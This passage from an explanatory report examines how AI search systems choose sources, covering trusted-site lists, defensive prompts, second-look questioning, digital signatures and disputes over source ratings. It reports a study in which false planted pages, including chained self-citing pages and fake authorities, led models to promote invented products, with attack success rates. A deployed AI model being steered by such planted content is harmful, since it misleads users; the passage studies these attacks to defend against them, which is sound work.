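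The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could object to an archive article only for being out of date, and to a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The web figure is still worrying, since 87 of the 110 objections were about trust. Web answers with a disputed source were also about as likely as the others to address the question and read well, so readers couldn't have identified them from the writing.

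A list of trusted websites in the prompt was a weak substitute for an approved collection. It raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%, so the model clearly didn't limit its citations to the list. The unlisted sites it cited weren't necessarily bad.

The choice of sources also varied for reasons unrelated to the list. Iceland's public broadcaster, RÚV, is the country's most widely used news source, yet the service never cited it in its 287 web answers. In the test of the list, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The test differed from the live service mainly in its citation format and in timing, by a few days. An institution that checks its sources once may therefore get different ones after a small technical change.

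Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the service's own archive to the sources that the web version prioritizes. This would take little work at first, but somebody would have to keep the archive up to date.

### Defensive instructions and second looks

Telling a model to be careful takes less work than maintaining a collection. In SearchGEO, the test with false pages promoting invented products, Chen and colleagues gave three models a defensive prompt. It contained a five-level ranking of evidence, an instruction to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and a warning that any page might be hostile. They also ran the models inside the OpenClaw assistant, with its standard instructions and tools. The table shows the attack success rates.

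| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but it was least reliable against chained citation, in which three false pages cite one another. That attack still succeeded in 68.2% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, slightly more than without the prompt. Instructing a model to find independent sources is of limited use if it can't recognize them. The researchers didn't measure how often models given the prompt wrongly rejected sound pages, so some of the improvement may have come from rejecting more pages in general, including sound ones.

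With OpenClaw, pages posing as an authority succeeded less often against two of the three models, but their success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues did not determine which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. They also had to tell the models to search, because MiniMax M2.7 otherwise did so in only 0.3% of cases, and an assistant that rarely searches will seem very safe in a test of planted pages.

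Mike Caulfield recommends asking the model to look again. While working with Google on teaching materials, he ran more than a thousand tests, marked the answers with a program he had built, and found that almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answer. He explains, in a comment quoted in kau.sh's *sorting prompt*, that a wrong answer is often just a first pass at describing what people believe. A second pass can then compare the evidence for each belief.

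The question has to be neutral, because a user who asks for proof that a photograph is fake may simply get it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photograph of Shirley Slade being real, the reply first described the evidence on both sides as compelling. Willison notes that it ended with the firm conclusion that the photograph was fake.

Caulfield has also turned this approach into prompts that anyone can use. His *Deep Background* prompt, developed in March 2025, has the model search for conflicting sources, sort the evidence and assess each source. Caulfield reports in *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers* that he tested an update to a related tool, SIFT Toolbox, on about 200 fact-checking prompts and was surprised by how well it worked. The results are encouraging, but Caulfield designed both the method and the tests,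 so other researchers would need to repeat them.

A second look probably works better when it involves new evidence. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1, and had a separate model rate the same answers. When an attack had succeeded, the separate model's ratings averaged 0.30, compared with 0.61 for the models' own ratings. For answers that had resisted the attack, the ratings were close, at 0.75 and 0.80. A model that only rereads a bad answer is therefore likely to rate it too generously. Caulfield's question prompts the model to weigh both sides and, in a search product, can lead to further searches.

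Each second look adds time and computing costs, and it happens only if the user asks for it or the company builds it into the product.

### What a signature can prove

A publisher could make its pages harder to imitate by signing them digitally. Software turns the text into a short code, called a hash, and signs the code with the publisher's secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the publisher signed this text. If someone changes a single word, the check fails. A certificate from a third party connects the public key to the publisher's name.

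Einarsson and colleagues mention Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, as one way for material to carry a record of its origin. They didn't test whether the standard improves answers.

A signature proves where a document came from, but not that its claims are true. Thomas Germain could have signed his page about eating hot dogs, and the signature would have correctly shown that he wrote it. The bixonimania preprints could also have carried valid signatures if the company issuing the certificates hadn't checked whether the preprints' author existed.

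Signatures would be more useful against impersonation. If the French magazine *Le Point* signed everything it published, a system could reject the video that imitated the magazine because the video had no valid signature. For an unfamiliar website, a missing signature means very little while few publishers use them. If 2% of honest pages and no dishonest ones carry a signature, finding that a page is unsigned lowers the odds that it is honest by only 2%.

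AI search systems would also have to keep the signature. An extraction program that keeps only the article could remove it, and splitting a page into passages would break a signature that covers the whole text. The system would need to check the signature before extracting or splitting the text, then store the result with every passage.

### Disputes over ratings

The most common objection to ratings is that they reflect the politics of whoever makes them. In the United States this has become a legal dispute. The conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its rating from NewsGuard. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which sides with NewsGuard, attributes the FTC's later actions against NewsGuard to that objection.

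The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded documents from NewsGuard. It also reached a settlement that barred the companies in an advertising merger from doing business with NewsGuard, according to *News-Rating Biz Escalates Fight Against 'Retaliatory' FTC Deal* (Koenig, 2026). NewsGuard sued in February 2026 and called both actions retaliation. The FTC replied that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard could not show retaliation, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026).

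A judge refused to block the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. On appeal, NewsGuard argued that the FTC wanted to suppress its journalism because of a belief that it rates conservative sites unfairly (summarised in MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026)). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges then questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered. The case is about what the government may do to a ratings company, so neither outcome would show whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate or biased.

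People who rate sources usually reply that they judge editorial practice, not opinions. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes the method its volunteers follow, so an outlet can at least argue that they applied it wrongly. In the Icelandic study, Einarsson and colleagues faced a similar objection, because their reviewers were students of European affairs who might favour joining the European Union. They answer that the reviewers judged trustworthiness, relevance and age, and that the scoring didn't reward agreement with any conclusion. They accept that this doesn't rule out bias.

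They also compared the reviewers' objections with a national survey of media use. The outlets that drew the most objections tended to be those the public considered least independent of political interests. Útvarp Saga drew the most, and its audience leans nationalist, so a critic could still see political bias in the result. The survey makes it less likely that the students' views alone explain the pattern, but it measures an outlet's reputation, not its accuracy.

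The objection that ratings exclude small and new publishers is harder to answer. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system, an unknown source has a prior of 0.35, so even a perfect match ranks below any government page with a similarity above 0.39. An unknown site would score higher if the system recognised it as a blog. The low prior in effect falsely rejects honest new publishers, but it also keeps out many planted pages, which tend to come from unknown sites.

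A system could instead look up an "unknown" publisher before deciding. This is fairer but slower, and there may be little to find. Of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments, Media Bias/Fact Check had profiles of only 29, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information.
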